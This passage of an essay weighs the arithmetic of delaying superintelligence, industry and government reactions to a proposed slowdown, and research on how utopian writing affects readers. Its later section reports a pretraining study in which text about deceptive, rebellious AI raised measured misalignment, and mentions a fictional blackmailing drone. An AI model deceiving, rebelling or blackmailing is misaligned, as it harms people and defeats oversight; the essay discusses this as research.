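|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 50 | 20% |

Very few people with 40 years left would accept a 97% chance of dying next week for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, although the gamble would slightly raise their expected lifespan. They may reasonably value the next 40 years, which include the people and plans they already have, more than any later 40. Bostrom allows for this in further models where extra years gradually count for less, and finds that fairly high risks are often still worth accepting.

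The simple case compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while most people who want to slow down want to build it later. To see what a delay has to achieve, suppose that the risk today is 20%. Building at once gives an expected 1,120 years. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.73%, so after a year's delay slightly fewer people would be left to benefit. The survivors would have lived one more year and would face a new risk *q*. The delay breaks even when

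0.9927 × (1 − *q*) × 1,400 + 1 = 1,120,

which gives a *q* of about 19.5%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by slightly more than half a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to bring it down to just under 15%.

These figures support a slowdown more than the 97% suggests. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is even roughly right, the delay would save years of life on average, even counting only people alive today. Similarly, for many sets of assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety from the real machine. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, since people would die during a long delay even if researchers learned nothing from it.

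### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom explicitly counts only people who already exist. If the survival of humanity also matters for the sake of later generations, even a small reduction in risk can justify a very long delay. Bostrom made that argument himself in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which uses similar arithmetic but counts all possible future lives. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts this way, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

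An average also doesn't show who gets the medicine. If only half of the world's people received it and the rest lived as long as before, the highest acceptable risk would still be about 94%. But at a 20% risk of catastrophe, each person without the medicine would lose an expected eight years and gain nothing, so that others could live for centuries. An author who uses Bostrom's argument for speed therefore needs to show that the benefits would reach the people who share the risk. Amodei was less sure about this than about any other part of his vision.

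The calculation leaves out consent, too. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so a 30-year-old who would rather have her ordinary lifespan can't refuse it without refusing for everybody.

An advocate of speed can reply that delay also happens to people without their consent. A man with motor neurone disease never agreed to wait ten years for a cure so that others would be safer. If everyone could veto both being put at risk and being made to wait, nothing would be permitted. This is a good reason not to demand unanimous consent, but the two cases are not quite alike, because someone who launches a machine that kills the 30-year-old has killed her, while someone who delays a cure has failed to save the man. Many people think killing is worse, and this is also the usual position in medical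 ethics. A hospital may not test a dangerous drug on unwilling patients, for example, even if the results would save more people than the test killed.

Someone will lose either way, so the fairest option is probably to let institutions decide, as long as both the sick and those unwilling to take the risk can influence them. Those institutions could also treat the two groups differently. For example, they might let dying patients volunteer for experimental drugs from narrower AI systems while holding back a machine that would put everyone at risk.

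### How the builders weigh destination against path

A company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of how it weighs the destination against the path than its leaders' writing about the future. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. By the calculation above, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If Amodei is right about what extra time could achieve, much longer delays would be worthwhile too.

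The obvious explanation is that Anthropic can't get the full benefit of a delay by acting alone. If it waited a year and its rivals did not, it would lose its lead and the world might be no safer. *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a report that Altman described the same problem to OpenAI's staff, saying the company was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. A company that cared only about its share price would offer the same explanation, so short voluntary delays reveal little about motives. A company would reveal more by supporting a binding law that hurt it more than its rivals.

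Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's September essay, but they did not all have the same thing in mind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Slowing only deployment would protect people from some accidents and misuse. But it would also widen the gap between what the companies could do and what everyone else could do or even know about. That would make a seizure of power easier, so this kind of slowdown offers little to people who worry about private power.

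Governments were less willing than the companies to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction is partly a result of the entente, Amodei's 2024 plan for democracies to gain a clear lead and then set the terms. He still wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety. Both policies are defensible, but together they give China reason to doubt that a slowdown is meant to protect its people too.

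Trump's refusal is awkward for anyone who thinks democratic control would make the path safer. An elected president considered the request and turned it down, while unelected executives were asking for more restraint. Karpf's objection still holds, because the executives can abandon their restraint whenever they choose. But someone who wants the path to be both slow and democratic may have to persuade voters first, and voters who are waiting for a cure will want to know how long they would have to wait.

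## How to describe a good future, and what the description does

Voters cannot decide how long to wait for a future with superintelligence until somebody describes it to them. Writers have found this surprisingly hard, and many descriptions of ideal societies put readers off. A description may also affect the machines, because developers train AI models on much of what people write about AI.

### Why described utopias repel readers

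In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky says he thinks detailed utopias almost always sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He asked several hundred people online to rate utopias from existing books and a few of his own. All of them averaged below 4 out of 5.

Karnofsky's example is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948). Its members work about four hours a day, choose where to work, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Each of these would be an improvement for most people, yet when Karnofsky pictures the community, he sees fake smiles and half-hearted tennis, and feels a vague pressure not to complain. When he learns that it raises children collectively and frowns on personal thanks, it begins to remind him of *Brave New World*.

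Like Yudkowsky, Karnofsky thinks utopias sound dull when their authors remove every difficulty. He adds that friends often grow close by suffering through something together or making fun of each other. Utopias sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of living, and readers imagine everyone being forced to live in one of those ways. They sound alien because readers value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and sense that something is missing.

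Karnofsky suspects that Huxley's job was easy, since almost any future sounds sinister if an author describes it in enough detail. That is a good reason for readers to distrust their unease at *Brave New World*, but the rulers' control over what people want would be wrong even in a society that felt familiar.

An author can avoid all three problems by being vague. The utopia that scored best in Karnofsky's poll let people do whatever they liked as long as they left others alone, and made everyone rich enough to afford it. This surprised him, because most respondents leaned left, and a utopia he had written around government did very badly. But a utopia this vague is hard to picture, so it doesn't move readers much.

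Single improvements scored far higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", an end to violent conflict, and an end to discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5. The poll was informal, and people judged the societies from a paragraph, without having lived in them. Still, the result fits Popper's view that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals.

Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, uses this result to build a range of worlds. At one end is the present world without cancer, which almost everyone would accept but few find inspiring. At the other, everyone always feels the greatest possible pleasure, which many people consider a dystopia. In one world between them, nobody has to work for food or medicine, and artists can do much more than they can now. A "song" might simulate fifty years of somebody's life, ending in a bar after a divorce, when the band plays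 exactly the right tune. People there still envy each other, fail in their careers and argue about taste.

His last suggestion is a waiting room with a door to each world. Everyone picks a door and a rule for reconsidering. One of his sample rules is to forget that the room exists and wake up in it ten years later. Someone who chose this rule and was miserable by the second year would be stuck for another eight, so an author who borrows the idea should probably add a way to leave early.

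### Whether a good future should frighten people

Yudkowsky argued in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that utopian writers go wrong by trying to be reassuring. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a good future to disturb people today in the same way, because it would be better and not because it had a hidden flaw.

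He tested this by inventing a world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. For example, people there kept science secret and had no textbooks, so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovery. He found this world more attractive than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to sound safe to nervous people. He began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea.

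Yudkowsky warns that shocking people does not show that an author is right, since most changes to a society would make it worse. His own change of mind is also weak evidence, because he had spent a long time imagining a world he had invented, and people can grow fond of many things that way. He published only a glimpse of that world, so readers could not judge whether they liked it too.

In "Actually Possible: Thoughts on Utopia" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different worry, that most utopias are too small. He does not mind much if they sound unappealing, because people's failure to describe a perfect society is very weak evidence about how good a society could be. He illustrates their smallness with a joke from Bostrom, in which the great apes consider evolving into humans and list unlimited bananas as an advantage. Humans did get the bananas, but an ape could not have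 imagined music or friendship by letter. A utopia that looks like the present with its problems removed may likewise leave out goods we cannot imagine.

Carlsmith calls such visions concrete, and contrasts them with sublime ones, which emphasise how far the future exceeds our understanding. People who describe the future in sublime terms are less likely to make the apes' mistake, but their descriptions may have no content. To supply some, he asks readers to remember the best moments of their lives, when they realised that life could be much better than they had thought. Those moments prove that such experiences are possible, and he sees no reason to think that human brains have reached the limit of how good experience can be.

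Describing a moment of joy works well for conveying how much might be at stake. It is less useful for judging a society, because it does not show who governs, who does the work or whether anyone can leave. The rulers in Huxley's Brave New World could have advertised soma in much the same way. Carlsmith thinks people should leave the details to a wiser and safer civilisation and concentrate for now on keeping the possibility open, and he does not offer the description as a plan.

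If Yudkowsky and Carlsmith are right, an author should find out what makes readers uncomfortable instead of removing everything that does. Franklin might have been appalled by women in parliament, out of prejudice, and also by a shed holding 30,000 chickens, which may be one of the modern world's worst faults.

### What fiction can convey

An argument can show that people would have enough to eat and could vote to dismiss the machines, but readers may accept it and still have no idea what they would do on an ordinary day. A novelist has to decide what a character does that day, whom she is annoyed with and what she hopes will happen. If the novelist can't think of anything, the society may have a problem that the argument doesn't cover.

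Fiction can also gradually make an unfamiliar world familiar. Karnofsky thinks the present would horrify people from 300 years ago if they arrived in it suddenly, but they might be comfortable with it if they had lived through every step. A long novel can give readers a little of that experience, and it can show the steps themselves, which most visions of life with superintelligence leave out. Monticelli and Frantzen (2024), in *Capitalist realism is dead long live utopian realism*, praise Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* for this. In the novel, people deal with climate change through many government and grassroots strategies at once, rather than through a single hero or invention.

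A good future is hard to portray in fiction because stories need conflict. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that writing guides say a story must contain conflict, while every utopia so far has been somewhere "you wouldn't actually want to live". Many writers avoid the problem by setting the action elsewhere. Karnofsky points out that *Star Trek* and Banks's Culture novels mostly take place where an advanced society meets a hostile one, so they show little of the utopia. But conflict can be personal rather than military. Two sisters who disagree about whether their mother should have her memory enhanced could fill a novel without making their society any worse.

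A story is not evidence that its society would work. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, the machines stay kind because Banks decided they would. A vivid story can also mislead. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study on stories about AI, one scholar remarks that thought experiments about AGI are very easy to talk about, but this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

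### Experiments on imagining a utopia

Some people say utopian thinking inspires reform, and others say it is a way to escape the world. Psychologists have run a few experiments relevant to this disagreement.

Fernando, Burden and colleagues recruited 201 Americans online for *Functions of Utopia* (2018). Some spent a few minutes writing about "an ideal or best possible society" and others wrote nothing, then all answered the same questions. On a seven-point scale, people who had imagined a utopia were more willing to act for social change, for example by volunteering or donating (4.76 against 4.34), less satisfied with their own society (2.61 against 3.18) and less inclined to call it fair (3.15 against 3.75). These differences are between a third and a half of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. Imagining a utopia made no significant difference to how much people wanted to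 escape into daydreams.

In a further experiment with 197 people, those who described their ideal society, either alone or before describing the present one, became more willing to act. Those who began with the present and then imagined the ideal did not differ from people who had imagined no utopia. The order may matter because starting with the ideal makes the present look like a problem to solve.

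In the surveys Fernando and colleagues ran before their experiments, people who often thought about ideal societies did report more escapism. The experiments found no such effect, so it seems more likely that imaginative people enjoy both than that utopias cause escapism. But the experiments had only about 40 or 50 people in each group, and they measured people's intentions a few minutes after they had imagined a utopia. Everyone also imagined their own utopia, and people reading somebody else's may react quite differently.

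### Ecological and science-fiction utopias

*Greens or space invaders* (2020), a later study by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues in the same research group, tested utopias that the researchers had written. Some participants were asked to imagine an ecological city with clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everyone. Others were asked to imagine a technologically advanced city where robots and computers "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire" and everybody is materially rich. A control group described an ordinary day in their own lives. The technologically advanced city is close to what many people promise superintelligence will bring.

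In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither city increased the desire to change society on average. Among people who imagined the ecological city, those who liked it more had a stronger desire for change and were more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the advanced city was not linked to either. People thought life in the ecological city would be warmer and happier, even after Fernando and colleagues adjusted for how much people liked the city overall. They rated the advanced city as less warm than their ordinary lives.

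The second experiment had 288 participants. The table gives average answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ecological city | Advanced city | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people liked the society | 5.54 | 4.25 | not asked |
| Belief that ordinary people could help to bring it about | 5.12 | 4.43 | not asked |
| Intention to act for the environment | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Striving to improve the environment | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
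| Striving to improve the economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |
| Striving to improve one's own life | 4.38 | 4.22 | 3.88 |

People who imagined the ecological city intended to do more for the environment than those who imagined the advanced one, by about half a standard deviation. Fernando and colleagues think this is partly because ordinary people can see how to help, such as by planting a tree or joining a campaign. Few people can design a robot, and many expect technology to advance whatever they do.

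The comparison was somewhat unfair to the advanced city, because two of the measures were about the environment and none was about technology. The two descriptions also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether people disliked the robots, the luxury or something else. Even so, the result should worry anyone who tries to win support for a future by promising that machines will satisfy every wish. The people who imagined this liked it only slightly more than they disliked it, and saw less for themselves to do.

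### What the public hopes and fears

Surveys show a similar pattern. In a study published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about the four hopes and four fears that recur in stories about AI. Only two, the hopes that AI would make daily life easier and help people live longer, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots, so many may have had films in mind.

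People have since had a chance to use the technology, and Americans have become more worried about it. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. In June 2025, when Pew asked 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned and 10% were more excited.

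In the same survey, half of respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. Yet about two thirds wanted AI to play some part in developing new medicines. An author who promises cures is therefore describing something most readers already want, but should expect questions about loneliness.

Worry about AI varies a great deal between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, 34% of people in the typical country were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. A description that reassures Americans may address worries that people elsewhere don't share.

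Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about machines that exceed people in nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, asked 2,000 American adults about such machines in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute's wording may have raised the 64% figure, since few people would say that a dangerous thing should go ahead before it is proven safe. All these surveys came before the public argument in 2026 about a slowdown.

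### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Descriptions of a good future usually come with warnings about what could go wrong. Some critics fear that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

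This is good evidence about individual readers, although a headline is much briefer than years of news coverage. It is weaker evidence about institutions. If a parliamentary committee uses its only hearing to discuss extinction, it has no time for welfare software, even if its members worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes individuals from institutions and notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are unresolved. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

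Warnings of extinction may also fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the story that resembles their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that, for these reasons, such warnings have not produced lasting public action. They say concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, and they wanted to know what raises concern. A message could raise a lot of concern and still leave people with a poor understanding of the danger.

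Someone describing a utopia can use part of this result without frightening anybody. If readers respond to threats to their own jobs and families, they may also respond to hopes for them. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* proposes that utopias and dystopias work in parallel, with utopias giving people something to strive for and dystopias giving them something to avoid. But the parallel is a theory, and a warning that works may not work when rewritten as a hope.

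### Stories that train machines

People who write about AI have recently had to consider how their writing might affect AI models. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust how it behaves (post-training). The pretraining text includes novels, essays and forum posts about AI. If most of them describe machines that deceive and rebel, a model might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

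In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behavior. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models and varied how much text about AI was in each one's training data. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the model misbehave notably more in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI instead lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

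This is fairly strong evidence that pretraining text can influence how a small model behaves. The leading models are many times larger and go through much more post-training, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. The added documents were also artificial and numerous. A single gloomy novel would be a tiny fraction of a model's training text, and the study gives no reason to think it would make a measurable difference.

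Asking writers to stop publishing dystopias would therefore be a mistake. Voters and engineers would lose warnings they need about what could go wrong, and the effect on the machines would be very small. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can add examples of good behaviour or leave out some of the bad ones without anyone else having to censor anything.

Utopian stories might not be the right material for training models. The blackmailing drone in *The Player of Games* comes from Banks's benevolent Culture, but a model that imitated it would be dangerous. The Machine in Forster's dystopia, meanwhile, never disobeys anybody. The important thing for training is how the machine in a story treats people, which can be separate from whether the story is hopeful.

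Developers who choose these examples also shape the model's character. If future models turn out to matter morally, a developer who gave them only stories about contented servants will have done what critics of willing servitude object to. Stories in which a machine openly refuses a wrong order and then accepts correction might be safer for people and less demeaning for the machine. Nobody yet knows whether a model would learn both behaviors from such stories.

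### Two ways to write the same future

Suppose a company writes that superintelligence will end scarcity and satisfy every human need. Another author might describe the same future like this:

> No child in Kisumu has died of malaria for eleven years. Achieng, who used to nurse children with the disease, works three days a week at the clinic because she likes the patients and they like her. Last spring the town ran its own water supply for a month without the machines, to make sure it still could. Her brother thought this was a waste of time and told everyone so.

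Evidence supports some of these choices. Karnofsky's poll supports beginning with a single evil such as malaria. The town's month without machines gives ordinary people a part to play, which may make readers more willing to act, if Fernando and colleagues are right about the ecological city. Their earlier experiment suggests describing Kisumu first and present-day malaria wards afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that then adding a warning about losing control of the machines will not make readers stop caring about present harms.

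Apart from Hoes and Gilardi's, these results are thin evidence, and the experiments on utopias did not involve superintelligence.

Other choices are matters of opinion. The passage includes Achieng and her brother because writers believe that readers need a particular person and a quarrel. Karnofsky would want a second town that lives quite differently. Yudkowsky would probably find the passage too comfortable and add a custom that Achieng's grandmother would have hated. Carlsmith might say that it still mostly describes more of the good things we already know. All of this advice is sensible, but none of these writers has shown that it works on other readers.

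Researchers could easily test this by giving the company's sentence to one group and the longer passage to another, then asking both a month later whether they wanted that future and what they would do to get it. They should also ask what might be wrong with it. If readers of the passage were keener but less able to name a cost, such as the money Kisumu spends on employing water engineers it rarely needs, the passage would be a better advertisement but less help to voters in deciding.
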